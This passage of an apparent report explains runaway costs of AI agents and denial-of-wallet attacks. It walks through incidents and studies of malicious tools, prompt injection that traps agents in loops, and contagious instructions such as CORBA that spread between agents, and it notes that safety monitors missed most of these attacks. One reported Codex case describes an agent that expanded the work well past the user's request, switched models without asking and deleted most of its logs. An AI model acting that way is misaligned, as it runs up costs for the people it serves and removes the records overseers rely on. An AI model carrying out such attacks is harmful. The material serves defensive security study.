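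The summaries may not work as well in commercial products either. In these tasks, a simple program could pick out the facts that mattered. Codex and Claude Code have to shorten conversations on any subject, and it is much harder to predict which detail of a long debugging session the agent will need an hour later.

### Delegation multiplies the conversations

Suppose an agent starts b others, each of these starts b more, and so on down to d levels below the first agent. The first level has b agents, the second has b², and the last has b^d. Counting the original agent, the total is

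S = 1 + b + b² + … + b^d

Multiplying S by b moves every term up by one power. Subtracting the original sum then cancels everything except the highest power and the 1, which leaves (b − 1)S = b^(d+1) − 1. So whenever b is greater than 1,

number of agents = (b^(d+1) − 1)/(b − 1)

With a fan-out of 4 and a depth of 4, there are (1,024 − 1)/3 = 341 agents, 256 of them on the lowest level. No single agent's behavior looks excessive, since each has started at most four others. One more level would bring the total to 1,365.

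If each of the 341 agents makes the 50 calls priced earlier, they read about 452 million tokens in total. On Fable 5.2 that costs about $3,600 without caching and $226 with it, even though no agent exceeds a limit of 50 turns. Agents on the same level can work at the same time, so the tree might finish in little more time than five ordinary runs in sequence, leaving a person less time to notice and intervene.

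Messages can multiply in the same way without delegation. Suppose three agents share a chat channel and each answers every message from the other two. One message leads to two replies, which lead to four, then eight. After ten rounds there are 2,047 messages, unless the hosts group messages before calling the model. With two agents, as in the relay between Ash and Flux, each message leads to a single reply, so the conversation gets longer but does not branch.

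A single Codex command can start several layers of subagents, as Vaughan notes in *Rollout Token Budgets in Codex CLI* (2026). Codex also has an optional mode in which the host's instructions let the model start subagents without an explicit request from the user. In *Rollout Token Budgets and Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026), Vaughan blames this mode for a "token explosion" described in a bug report.

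A subagent costs more if it starts with a copy of its parent's history, because its P then includes everything the parent has accumulated. Suppose the parent has 100,000 tokens of history and starts 100 subagents that make 50 calls each. Copying the history adds 500 million tokens to what the subagents read, which would cost $4,000 on Fable 5.2 without caching and $100 at the cached rate.

A user of OpenAI's developer forum described this effect in *Sub Agents are Fully Hydrating Parents Context*. The user's 360 subagents, started from a long conversation, consumed 2.6 times as much as 352 subagents that someone else had started in a new session. Another user examined the Codex source code and found that a subagent inherits the parent's retained conversation by default, but not its reasoning. This default plausibly explains the difference, though the factor of 2.6 shouldn't be taken as typical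 because it comes from an informal comparison between two people's machines.

### Retries that ran up a bill

A global financial-services company used an agent to reconcile anomalies in its accounting ledger. When the agent reached a corrupted null value, an entry with no usable content, it called a formatting tool, which failed. The agent kept trying to correct the record, making more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour and running up about $50,000 in cloud charges. It also disrupted live transactions because it could write directly to the company's billing databases.

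Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, attributes these details to Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report based on field observations by Google's security business. Pogorelec (2026), in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, a trade-press article on the same report, gives the same sum. Churchill mentions only one agent and says it was eventually caught, but doesn't explain what stopped it.

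The figures leave some doubt about what the agent was calling. The average call cost more than $3, enough for about 400,000 tokens of uncached input on Fable 5.2. The agent also made more than four calls per second, although an agent in an ordinary loop has to wait for each reply before sending the next request.

For comparison, Tom's Hardware reports that OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, ran about 100 Codex agents with two colleagues. The agents made 206,000 requests on the day he published his figures. Spread over a full day, that is about 8,600 an hour, little more than half the rate of the single accounting agent. Over 30 days, his requests cost an average of 17 cents each.

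The accounting agent may therefore have sent many calls in parallel, or many of the charges may have been for paid services other than a language model. Mandiant works directly with the companies it writes about, so it is in a good position to know. But this company is anonymous, so outsiders can't check the invoice or find out what the 15,000 calls were.

Retries also seem to have caused most of a $6,531.30 bill from Amazon Web Services (AWS) in May 2026. An agent with the username JertLinc3522 was instructed to index DN42, a network on which hobbyists practise running internet infrastructure, and rented five large servers with 48 virtual processors each to do it. According to Cross (2026), in *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network*, a server costing $10 a month could have done the job. Cross reports that the agent hit errors during setup and kept redeploying the same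 template, which created duplicate servers each time.

AWS charges for a server as long as it exists, so every failed attempt added a continuing expense. If an agent retries at regular intervals and never deletes the old servers, its total cost grows the way a conversation's does when the host keeps the history. Here the cost was mostly machine time, which a token budget would not have limited.

The agent's owner shut it down after about a day, writing that the cost was too high. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894. An owner who watches only the bill could take a day to notice the problem. AWS logs the start of a server or a model call within minutes, but the cost appears in the billing data a day later (InfoQ, 2026).

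A second agent played at most a minor part. A Korean-language summary, *AI agent bankrupted their operator while trying to scan DN42*, mentions that the agent created a subagent to join the network's chat channel, but nothing connects this subagent to the servers. The case was not purely an accident, because some DN42 members tried to waste the agent's resources with misleading requests and "tarpits", traps meant to keep an automated visitor busy. It is unclear how much this added to the bill.

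The main source is *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026), a first-hand account by a member of the network. Kelly, writing on a software vendor's blog, notes that the original request to join is behind a sign-in page and that the email reporting the bill is missing from the public archive. Outsiders therefore have to rely on Lan Tian and on what the owner chose to report. The duplicate-server explanation needs particular caution because Cross attributes it to the owner but wrongly identifies Lan Tian as the owner.

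In both cases the agent kept trying to finish its task, and another attempt can look reasonable when the agent can't see the cost. Zhang and colleagues observe that the model chooses its next step from the state of the task, while the host holds the running total. Unless the host passes that total on, the thousandth retry looks much the same to the model as the second.

Runaway loops may do worse damage than wasting money, as the disrupted transactions at the financial company suggest. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a collection of incidents from the security vendor Cyera, includes services brought down by runaway agent loops in a group of 30 cases where agents took systems offline or caused physical disruption.

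### Hundreds of child tasks

The most expensive reported accident involves delegation, but the evidence for it is weak. *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs* (Cross, 2026) describes a user who asked Codex to check a product's user interface on July 10, 2026. Codex started 826 child tasks from this one request. It also switched from GPT-5.5 to the more capable GPT-5.6 Sol/Ultra without asking, and extended the work to the product's servers, login system, audits and release.

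The user had no spending limits or alerts. Cross estimates that the tokens cost $78,000, an average of $94 per child task. It isn't clear what ended the run. The agent had deleted most of its logs, and the user could recover only basic data on about 2,550 conversation threads.

If each agent started four others, the tree would pass 826 agents on its fifth level. But the first agent could also have started all the tasks itself, and it is hard to tell without the logs. The tasks may even have ended normally. In that case no agent was stuck, and the fault lay in an agent that kept finding new work to delegate, most of it unrelated to the interface check the user wanted.

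The reported numbers are also hard to reconcile. One group of 104 tasks reportedly used 147.9 billion tokens. The $78,000 estimate also covers 722 other tasks, so it implies a price of at most 53 cents per million tokens for the 104. Steinberger paid an average of $2.16 per million for 603 billion tokens, with GPT-5.5 as his most-used model. At that price, the 104 tasks alone would have cost about $320,000. The tasks may have made unusually good use of caching, the estimate may be too low, or the counters may have counted the same tokens several times. Cross calls them "local" counters, which suggests that the counts came from the user's machine and not from OpenAI's billing system.

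The account concerns an unnamed user and comes from the same writer who misidentified the owner of the DN42 agent. The general story is credible because Codex can start several layers of subagents. But the $78,000 figure is much less reliable than the DN42 bill, for which there is at least an exact amount and a named witness to the events.

### Large bills without a runaway loop

Branden Jenkins, chief executive of the software company Maxio, noticed that a weekend of coding with Claude had cost him $1,000. He had set up a prepaid wallet that charged his card another $1,000 whenever it ran out. Lichtenberg (2026) interviewed him for the *Fortune* article *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens*, so the story is first-hand, but the explanation for the waste is Jenkins's own.

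A prepaid balance normally limits spending, because the agent has to stop when the money runs out. The automatic refill removed that limit and left Jenkins's own attention as the only control. Most of his staff had spending limits and needed approval to exceed them, but he had no limit.

Jenkins was steering a single agent from his phone, even during dinner, so this was not a runaway loop. He blames some of the cost on the agent's mistakes. He also describes approving one suggestion after another until the project had moved in a direction he didn't want. A turn limit might not have helped, because each new message from Jenkins could have reset the count.

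Ordinary agent work can also be expensive. Lichtenberg cites an estimate by the research firm Gartner that agents need 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as a standard chatbot exchange. Migdal used Codex on its default settings, including automatic compaction, for one fairly typical set of code changes. Codex ran up to seven subagents at a time, and the tokens came to $283.44 at list prices. Within 24 hours, the job had used up the usage included in his company's subscription and a further $270.

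High spending can also come from work that people want done, as it did for Steinberger's team. His agents reviewed proposed code changes, searched for security flaws and removed duplicate bug reports. They cost $1,305,088.81 in 30 days, 26 times as much as the accounting agent, and his employer, OpenAI, covers the bill. An average request used about 79,000 tokens, close to what the formula gives for the 78th call of a run with P at 2,000 and T at 1,000.

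## Denial of wallet as an attack on AI agents

In a denial-of-wallet attack, someone deliberately causes the kind of bill that the accounting agent ran up by accident. The attacker doesn't need to break into a system or steal data, and the agent may still complete its task correctly.

### From cloud bills to agents

The idea of a denial-of-wallet attack comes from cloud computing. If an attacker floods a website that runs on one server, the server becomes overloaded and the site goes down. If a cloud customer has set the site to rent more servers as traffic grows, the site stays up, but the customer pays for the extra servers. Security researchers called such attacks "fraudulent resource consumption" or "economic denial of sustainability", and Zhang and colleagues list them as forerunners of attacks on agents' bills.

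In 2021, Daniel Kelly and colleagues formalised denial of wallet for serverless computing. Zhang and colleagues summarise the group's definition of the attack as forced financial exhaustion in pay-as-you-go services. A serverless provider runs the customer's code whenever a request arrives and charges for each run. The customer has no fixed number of servers, so server capacity does not limit the bill.

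Early attacks designed to raise the cost of running language models mostly targeted a single reply, for example by using a prompt that produced an extremely long answer or by hiding a decoy puzzle in a document. The maximum length of a reply caps its cost. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Max Tokens* that this cap does much less to limit the cost of agents. If one reply can contain at most M output tokens, then n replies can contain up to n × M, and an attacker may be able to influence n.

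Running up an agent's bill can also take less effort than running up a serverless bill, which generally requires the attacker to keep sending requests. One message or web page can be enough with an agent, because the agent's own loop generates the remaining calls.

### Denial of service, theft and hijacking

A denial-of-wallet attack makes a system expensive to run but may leave it working normally, whereas a denial-of-service attack makes it unavailable. The same attack can do either, depending on the victim's settings. If the owner has set no budget, the cost keeps growing. A budget limits the loss, but the attacker can use it up and stop the agent before it finishes its job. If the budget is monthly, the attacker can shut the agent down until the next month.

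An attacker can also run up a bill with a stolen API key, the credential that identifies a paying account. The attacker sends requests straight to the model provider, and the owner can stop them by cancelling the key. In a denial-of-wallet attack, the victim's own host makes every call, so cancelling its key would also stop legitimate work.

In hijacked computation, the attacker wants the results of the work. MITRE's entry for the attack technique *Resource Hijacking* gives the example of mining cryptocurrency on other people's machines. *LeechHijack* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates a version for agents, using a malicious MCP tool that does its advertised job but adds an unrelated task to the data it returns. The agent solves this task as if it were part of the user's request, which gives the attacker free computation. The attack succeeded 77.25% of the time on average across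 four families of models and raised resource use by 18.62%.

A denial-of-wallet attack aims to increase the user's costs, so the additional tokens can be nonsense. An attacker who hijacks an agent for free computation wants the extra cost to stay small, so that the user doesn't notice and the computation continues.

Prompt injection can serve either purpose. An attacker may inject instructions that make an agent repeat itself, but such instructions are sometimes unnecessary. For instance, a malicious search tool could return padded but plausible results and always offer another page.

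### What OWASP and MITRE call it

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), which publishes widely used lists of software risks, has several names for the threat. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a catalogue of threats to agents, defines "Resource Overload" as an attack on an AI system's computing, memory and service capacity that degrades performance or causes failures. This definition is closer to denial of service because it doesn't mention money. The catalogue also describes a "reflection loop trap", in which an attacker traps an agent in endless self-analysis, but lists it under the manipulation of an agent's goals. It also warns that threats can grow in multi-agent systems through dependencies between agents and "cascading failures".

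OWASP's top-ten list of risks for language-model applications has an entry called "Unbounded Consumption". SC Media's *OWASP warns of ‘unbounded consumption’ risks in AI models* reported that the 2025 entry covered both denial of service and denial of wallet. The entry ranked tenth on the 2025 list and, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, ranks sixth on the 2026 list. The higher rank reflects greater concern, though not necessarily more attacks.

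The closest match to denial of wallet is *Agentic Resource Consumption* (AML.T0034.002) in ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It describes adversaries who get an agent to make computationally expensive tool calls that waste resources and use up API budgets. They may use prompt injection or poison a tool's data to do this. The waste can come from unnecessary queries, excessive fan-out or many different tool calls.

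### Who the attacker can be

The simplest attacker is a user. Anyone who can write to a company's customer service agent can ask it to do more work than the company wants to pay for. Users control their own requests but usually not the agent's tools or standing instructions, though some business software lets customers connect their own tools.

An attacker who controls the text of a web page, email or bug report can wait for an agent to read it and never has to contact the agent directly. Shapira and colleagues cite research in which prompt injection led agents into infinite action loops with a success rate above 80%.

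A tool's operator controls its results and usually its description. The operator may be malicious from the start, or an attacker may take over a server that agents already use. Zhang and colleagues mainly study takeovers and assume that the attacker can change only the results. An owner who approved the tool after checking its name and description would see no difference.

A skill author can supply both instructions and programs. *Clawdrain* (Dong and Lu, 2026) points out that in OpenClaw, the host adds the instructions of every enabled skill to every model call. A skill with needlessly long instructions therefore costs the agent's owner money even if the agent never uses it.

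Other agents can deliver an attack as well, and some attacks spread from one agent to the next.

### Three ways to raise the cost

The token cost of a run is the sum of the charges for its model calls, so an attacker can raise it by increasing the input per call, the output per call or the number of calls.

Padding in a tool's output adds input tokens to every later model call for as long as the host keeps it in the context. Suppose a tool returns 10,000 unnecessary tokens after the first of 50 model calls. The model reads them in each of the remaining 49 calls, for a total of 490,000 extra input tokens. On Claude Fable 5.2, these cost $3.92 without caching and about $0.18 with it.

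Output costs five times as much per token as uncached input on both Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra. An attacker can increase output by getting the model to write long analyses or long tool inputs. If the host keeps this text, it also becomes input for later calls.

Increasing the number of calls is particularly effective because each new call reprocesses the accumulated history. The attacker has to give the agent a plausible reason to continue, such as another page of results, another round of checks or an unfinished job.

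### Experiments with tools and skills

Zhou and colleagues tested malicious tool servers in a simulated agent loop with six models, including Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large. They used 464 requests from two collections of tool-use tasks, and each request originally called for a single tool. The malicious server withheld the real answer until the agent had called it several times, and it required each call to include long filler text. An automated search adjusted the server's wording to make the attack more effective.

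On one set of tasks, Mistral Large generated an average of 57,255 output tokens per request, 658 times the average of 87 when the server was not malicious. The smallest increase for any model was 66-fold. An older attack on a single reply produced at most about 13,000 tokens.

In 76% to 96% of requests, depending on the model and task set, the attack worked and the user still got a correct answer. Models used to check whether an agent's behaviour is safe flagged less than 3% of the attacked runs, which isn't surprising, since the filler was harmless apart from its cost. Limits on tokens or tool calls capped the damage, but the attack tended to use up the full limit.

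Dong and Lu tested a similar scheme in a working OpenClaw installation, where the agents, unlike the simulated ones, could write and run programs. A malicious skill replaced the malicious server. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Flash began writing short scripts to produce the filler instead of generating it token by token. Claude Sonnet 4.6 spent more effort on trial and error, but no model's typical output exceeded 5,333 tokens.

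Most of the cost came from rereading the growing context. The skill raised input to between 2.7 and 16.4 times that of an ordinary request. Zhang and colleagues cite a factor of 6 to 7 for Clawdrain, which seems to come from an earlier version of the study. The most expensive setting raised the cost of a request from 2 cents to 29 cents on Gemini and from 19 cents to $1.01 on Claude. These are upper bounds based on list prices. Claude also failed to return the right answer in the $1.01 setting.

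Output in Dong and Lu's tests rose by a factor of 2 to 16, far less than in the simulator. The models differ, so the comparison is imperfect. It still suggests that attacks based on filler are much less effective against an agent that can write code, though the repeated calls still cost money.

Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Overthinking Loops in Agents*, focused on the number of calls. They added 14 malicious tools to the 44 normal ones available to Qwen-Code, a coding assistant. Some of the malicious tools sent the agent through checks and refinements that led back to the beginning. Others required repetition or added side tasks. Each step could look like normal, careful work.

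The researchers ran five models on seven programming problems, all of which the models could solve under normal conditions, and repeated every configuration five times. With the malicious tools, MiniMax-M2 used an average of 6.5 million tokens, 142 times the 45,900 it used without them. Its average running time rose from 82 seconds to almost 38 minutes. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the smallest increase in token use, a factor of 5.5. Some runs reached the experiment's limits without producing any output.

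Nearly a quarter of the coding agent's tools were malicious, so this was a severe test. The researchers also tried a general-purpose agent with 100 normal tools and the same 14 malicious ones. Token use rose by a factor of up to 14.6. Accuracy on a set of science questions barely changed for most models, but three models scored below 10% on a programming test. An owner who checked only the answers might notice the attack on programming tasks but miss it on science questions.

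Lee and colleagues then tried a method that shortens each step of a model's reasoning by suppressing hesitation. It didn't help much because the attack works by adding steps. Token use under attack still reached 15.4 times the normal level.

### DoW-Bench and the length of a run

Zhang and colleagues call their test system DoW-Bench. Its main experiment consists of 243 runs with models from six families, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. In the attacked runs, the agent searched for documents and the attacker controlled what the search returned. Of the six kinds of attack, four enlarged the search results, one made the agent produce long output and one made it call one tool after another.

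The factor is a run's total input divided by the input of its first call, and the highest was 14,293. Results varied widely, largely with how long the agent kept running. On Llama 3.3, all nine runs with the most direct attack ended within two turns, and their average factor was 23. A more gradual attack kept the agent working longer and averaged 386.

In a separate test, the researchers compared attacked and normal runs that all lasted four turns. The direct attack raised the cost by 25% with one provider and 31% with the other. The gradual attack raised it by less than 1% with one provider and not at all with the other. Padding alone does little damage in a short run, so limiting the number of turns removes much of the effect. The study's figures of 14,293 and 1.31 both describe padded search results, so the size of the reported effect depends heavily on which runs are compared.

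### A customer who attacks the provider

*OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, 2026) considers a company that sells agent-based business software by subscription. Each customer pays the same fee however much the agent does, and the company pays for the model. A malicious customer connects a tool that reports whether a background job, such as a staff directory update, has finished, and asks the agent to confirm that the job is complete before stopping. The tool reports truthfully, but if new changes keep arriving, the job never finishes and the agent keeps checking.

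The attack needed both the tool and the additional request. In one task, the agent made four calls with only the tool and seven with only the request. With both, it made five calls if no changes were arriving. If changes kept arriving, it made 40 calls, 36 of them status checks, and reached the experiment's limit on turns.

Across selected tasks and four models, resource use rose by factors between 1.4 and 94. The largest increase was in API requests by an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5, which rose from 29 to more than 2,700. Token use rose by a median factor of 8.7. The agents still completed the original task every time. Five scanners for malicious tools flagged none of the 22 tools tested, which makes sense because the tools worked as described.

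The agent arguably does nothing wrong, because the customer asked for confirmation. It is still an attack, because the company pays for checks it never agreed to buy. The main uncertainty is whether changes in a real service would be frequent enough for the attack to work, since Yu and colleagues simulated the stream of changes.

### Why the factors can't be compared

An amplification factor is the amount of a resource used under attack divided by a baseline. The five studies measure different resources and use different baselines.

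| Study | Attacker | Largest factor | Resource measured | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Tool operator | 658 | Output tokens | Same tasks with an honest server |
| Lee and colleagues | Tool operator | 142 | All tokens | Same problems without the malicious tools |
| Dong and Lu | Skill author | 16 | Input tokens | An ordinary request |
| Zhang and colleagues | Tool operator | 14,293 | Input tokens over a whole run | The first call of the same run |
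| Yu and colleagues | Customer | 94 | Requests to application interfaces | Same task without the added tool and request |

Zhang and colleagues' measure gives high values even without an attacker. In the ordinary 50-call run from the earlier cost example, the total input was 662 times that of the first call, which exceeds the highest factor in *Beyond Max Tokens*. Over 100 calls, the factor is 2,575.

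A small baseline also produces a large factor. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, Seed-32B wrote 85,037 output tokens per request under attack, and Mistral Large wrote 57,255, about a third fewer. But Seed normally wrote 1,298 tokens and Mistral only 87, so the attack multiplied Seed's output by 66 and Mistral's by 658. The same effect may help explain the low factors for OpenClaw, which loads so many instructions that an ordinary request used between 13,000 and 61,000 input tokens.

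The turn limit on a run can also determine how much an attack multiplies an agent's calls. When Yu and colleagues asked a Qwen model to create a channel and post a message, their attack multiplied its calls by 10 under a limit of 40 turns and by 40 under a limit of 200. The agent ran until it reached the limit in both cases, so a higher limit would probably have multiplied the calls further.

In attacks on computer networks, an amplification factor usually compares the traffic that reaches the victim with the traffic the attacker sends, so it indicates how little the attacker needs to send to do damage. The factors in the table instead compare the victim's use under attack with another amount of the victim's own use. They don't measure the resources an attacker needs to build a malicious tool and get people to install it.

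### Large factors and small bills

Among the attacked runs in DoW-Bench for which Zhang and colleagues had a price, the most expensive cost $3.40. That is 136 times the cost of the most expensive normal run, which was 2.5 cents. This ratio is about a hundredth of the headline figure for tokens. The average attacked run cost $0.82.

A single request would also cost little after Zhou and colleagues' 658-fold increase in output tokens. At GPT-6 Astra's rate, 57,255 output tokens cost $2.86 and 87 cost less than half a cent, not counting the input.

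These sums become serious over many runs. At $0.82 each, 10,000 attacked runs would cost $8,200. A malicious user would have to start all 10,000, which the owner could prevent by limiting each user's requests. The operator of a popular tool, however, could wait for agents to call it. If the runs belonged to thousands of different owners, each might see only a slightly higher bill.

Some attacks could be expensive even without repetition. In Lee and colleagues' experiment with the coding assistant, GLM-4.6 used an average of 33.8 million tokens per problem. If these were all input tokens on Fable 5.2, they would cost about $270 without caching and $7 at the cached rate. A team that used the compromised tools for a hundred problems a day could lose $27,000 or $700 a day, depending mostly on whether caching worked.

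### Machines, memory and mail

An owner who runs a model on its own computers has no token bill but can still lose capacity. Zhou and colleagues measured this on a machine with eight graphics processors. While processing text, a model server stores intermediate results in memory called the KV cache. Normal requests usually filled less than 1% of this cache, while attacked requests filled 35% to 74%. Unrelated work on the same machine slowed by about half, and energy use rose by a factor of 100 to 560.

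Attacks can also tie up an agent's time. In one of Yu and colleagues' command-line tasks, an agent that normally finished in about 22 seconds ran under attack until it reached the 20-minute time limit.

Other flaws are in how an agent's software handles files, processes and memory. AgentDoS, a tool that Zhang and colleagues cite, searches for these flaws by feeding agents many varied inputs, guided by partial information about what happens inside the program. It found 36 ways to exhaust resources in 16 of 20 open-source agents. This suggests that the problem is common in open-source agents, though it doesn't show that anyone has exploited these flaws.

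Attackers can also target storage. In the fifth case study of *Agents of Chaos*, ten messages filled a mail server. A token budget offers little protection against this, because messages can use up the space without many model calls.

### What the attacker gains

The victim's money goes to the model provider, so a denial-of-wallet attacker usually earns nothing directly. A competitor or a disgruntled customer might want to cause the loss anyway. An attacker planning a break-in might first disable the agent that watches for intrusions by using up its budget. A tool operator who charges per call, however, would profit from each repeated call and could blame the agent for making it.

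The studies don't show how strong these motives are. Zhang and colleagues say they don't address the attacker's incentives or how common the attack is. Denial of wallet looks like a worse way to make money than hijacking an agent for free computation. But attackers may not need a strong motive, because putting hostile text on a web page costs almost nothing.

In all five studies, the researchers attacked their own agents, often in simulated environments. None of the studies reports an attack by an outside criminal. Lee and colleagues note that malicious MCP packages have appeared on npm, a public software registry, so attackers already use this route to reach agents. Lee and colleagues don't say that any of these packages was designed to run up a bill.

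The DN42 case comes closest to an attack outside the laboratory, because some members of the hobby network tried to waste the agent's resources. But the agent's own retries probably caused most of the bill.

Real attacks could easily go unrecognised, because an attacked run produces the same kinds of charges as a long legitimate one and the user may still receive a correct answer. Dong and Lu note that a scheduled run may show the user nothing while it is happening, although it leaves logs and usage records. The owner would have to examine those records to find out why the agent kept going, and in the reported $78,000 Codex case the agent had deleted most of them.

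## Attacks that pass from agent to agent

A padded search result raises the bill of the agent that reads it. In a multi-agent system, the harm can spread because agents also read each other's output. Suppose the agent that reviews the car slogan reads a hostile instruction on a web page and repeats it in its comments. The writer then receives the instruction in a message it has been instructed to act on. An attacker who reaches one agent may therefore be able to keep a whole group busy.

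### One step along a chain

In *Breaking Agents*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2025) used prompt injection to make agents repeat an action until they reached their maximum number of iterations. They call this an "infinite loop", although every loop stopped at that maximum. They measured how often agents failed at their tasks but did not count tokens.

The researchers began with single agents in a simulated environment, where the attacker could add text to the user's request. The attacks raised the failure rate from 15.3% to 59.4% with GPT-3.5-Turbo and from 9.1% to 32.1% with GPT-4. The researchers then built two working agents, one to handle Gmail and one to analyse spreadsheet files. Neither agent failed any of its tasks when it was not under attack.

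In the first multi-agent test, several email agents wrote to one another, and the attacker controlled one of them. The loop instruction caused a failure rate of 30%. In the second test, a spreadsheet agent supplied results to an email agent, and the failure rate was 80%, even though the spreadsheet agent had ignored every hostile instruction that the researchers hid in its files. An agent that resists an attack can apparently still pass it to a weaker one.

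However, the attacker in the second test had direct access to the spreadsheet agent, so the result doesn't show that an outsider could start the chain by planting a file. The attack also only had to travel one step.

### Blocked agents and contagious instructions

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) claim in *CORBA* (Contagious Recursive Blocking Attacks) that one message can disable every agent it can reach.

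In their definition, an agent is blocked from time t₀ if it gives the same useless response R to the attacker's instruction P at every later step:

response to P at time t = R, for all t ≥ t₀

R contains P, so when the host feeds R back to the agent, the agent receives the instruction again and the same thing happens on the next turn. Unlike a deadlocked agent, a blocked agent therefore keeps running, and its owner pays for every turn.

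An instruction is contagious if the agent also sends R to its neighbours, meaning the agents it can message directly. Each neighbour finds P in the message, produces R and passes it on. In CORBA, an affected agent sends R both to itself and to its neighbours. If Reach(b) is the set of agents that messages from the entry agent b can get to, directly or through others, the claim is:

for every agent r in Reach(b), there is a finite delay d such that r is blocked from time t₀ + d

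The attack blocks the entry agent's neighbours after one step, their neighbours after two, and so on, so it needs at most n − 1 steps to block a group of n agents. This limit assumes that every agent obeys the instruction and every host delivers the messages. Only experiments can show how close a real attack comes to it.

The chance that an agent ignores the instruction matters most over long routes. If each transfer succeeds 90% of the time, the instruction gets through five transfers only 59% of the time. A blocked agent sends the instruction again on every turn, so a neighbour that ignored it by chance may obey it later. A model that reliably refuses will still stop the spread along that route.

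### CORBA against a simpler attack

Zhou, Li and colleagues tested groups of 3, 5 and 10 agents in two frameworks, AutoGen and Camel. The agents could talk freely, and each saw the whole group's messages. The researchers attacked one randomly chosen agent and measured the share of agents that became blocked, averaged over ten trials. For comparison, they used a plain command, adapted from *Breaking Agents*, that told an agent to repeat its last action many times and ask others to do the same.

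The AutoGen results were as follows, with CORBA's figure first and the plain command's second.

| Model | 3 agents | 5 agents | 10 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% / 100% | 84% / 80% | 79% / 52% |
| GPT-4 | 77% / 70% | 86% / 72% | 66% / 41% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 70% / 87% | 22% / 74% | 30% / 31% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63% / 73% | 64% / 62% | 56% / 44% |

CORBA blocked more agents than the plain command in 14 of the 24 combinations of framework, model and group size, fewer in eight, and the same number in two. The plain command did better in all six combinations with GPT-3.5-Turbo, which a later version of the study replaced with the small open model Qwen2.5-7B. CORBA's advantage was clearest in groups of ten, where it led by 12 to 28 points in five of the six combinations with other models.

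CORBA reached its peak after an average of 1.9 turns in groups of ten, while the plain command took 3.4 to 4.1. CORBA's average was the same for every model and both frameworks, so it probably reflects how the groups took turns. If the agents speak in a fixed order and all hear every message, the instruction can affect all the others in the first round when the entry agent speaks first. Otherwise it needs a second round. The expected average is then 2 − 1/n, which is 1.9 for ten agents and 1.8 for five, matching the measured averages.

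The researchers also limited which agents could message each other, arranging them in chains, cycles, trees, stars and random networks. CORBA blocked a larger share of agents than the plain command did with all four models in all five arrangements, by at least 16 percentage points. It did best in stars, where one central agent connects all the others and a message needs at most two transfers to get from any agent to any other. There it blocked 92% to 98% of agents after about four turns. In chains, it blocked 78% to 88% after about six turns. For three of the four models, it blocked the smallest share in random networks, between 67% and 73%.

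These shares are high, but they fall short of the claim that every reachable agent ends up blocked. In a separate test with six agents in open conversation, CORBA blocked nearly all of them within 20 turns.

Zhou, Li and colleagues also tested defences that look for suspicious text. A monitor based on GPT-4o, which rated how dangerous the agents' messages were, intercepted less than a quarter of the attacks. A check for unnatural wording could barely distinguish CORBA's text from normal text. These defences suited the attack poorly because a request to repeat something is neither violent nor badly written. The 2025 version of the study doesn't test a limit on turns or on forwarding. It measures how widely the attack spread, but doesn't report how many tokens or how much money it used.

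### Newer models

The models in both studies are old, and the plain command would probably fail today. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested similar injections, which tell the model to ignore its previous instructions. They succeeded at most 0.5% of the time on GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Attacks designed by hand for each scenario succeeded only 2.1% to 5.6% of the time. CORBA's instruction looks more innocent than a command to ignore everything else, so it may do better.

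In *Attacking and Defending Multi-Agent Collaborative Filtering Systems Through Connectivity*, Hu, Xie and colleagues (2026) reproduced CORBA with a newer model, Qwen3-235B, in a film recommendation system. Each of the 100 users and each film had its own agent. On every turn, a user agent considered one to three films, and then it and the films' agents updated their memories. The attacker was stronger than in the original study and placed the instruction in many agents from the start.

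The attack spread quickly and then levelled off. It spread faster when users considered more films per turn, but three films led to about the same final level as two. Simple arithmetic helps explain this. If a share p of the films carries the instruction and a user meets k of them, then

chance of meeting at least one affected film = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a quarter of the films are affected, the chance is 25% for one film, 44% for two and 58% for three, so each additional film adds less than the one before.

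More contact between agents can also help a group recover, because affected agents hear more from unaffected ones. Each memory update rewrites what an agent remembers and partly erases the instruction. Hu and colleagues compare this to an infection that leaves no immunity, because a recovered agent can pick up the instruction again. They found newer models harder to attack, with Claude 4.5 models the most resistant, but they tested this with a misinformation attack, not CORBA.

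Newer models are still vulnerable to attacks that exploit how a team of agents divides its work. Malla and Siby (2026), in *From Monoliths to Swarms*, built a team of specialist web agents in CrewAI and gave the attacker control only over web pages. A user asked the team to read product reviews before a purchase. The attacker used one malicious site to learn the shopping agent's role and get it to bring in the research agent, then used a second site to get the research agent to hand a task back to the shopping agent. Each step looks normal on its own, but together they create a loop in which the two agents delegate to each other.

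The attack succeeded 80% of the time on average with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, none of which detected it under normal instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected it 92% of the time. Asking the agents to reason before acting didn't help, and added safety instructions worked well for only one model. A single agent with the same tools was immune because it had no other agent to delegate to.

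The circle ended quickly because CrewAI treats delegation as a tool call that stays open until the other agent answers. When the shopping agent started another delegation while its first was still open, the framework reported an error and ended the run. Malla and Siby counted this crash as a successful attack, so they demonstrated denial of service but not a large bill. A framework that could handle nested delegation would avoid the crash, but the agents might then keep delegating until a limit stopped them.

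The most recent evidence comes from *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition*, a 2026 study of networks in which each agent can split up a task and pass parts of it on. In the study, each of three attacks by a malicious agent significantly increased running time and token use, both with GPT-6.1 Sol and with the smaller Qwen3.8-27B. Accuracy with GPT-6.1 Sol fell only slightly. For two of the attacks, this is probably because the extra handoffs between agents gave them more chances to share information.

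### What a limit would change

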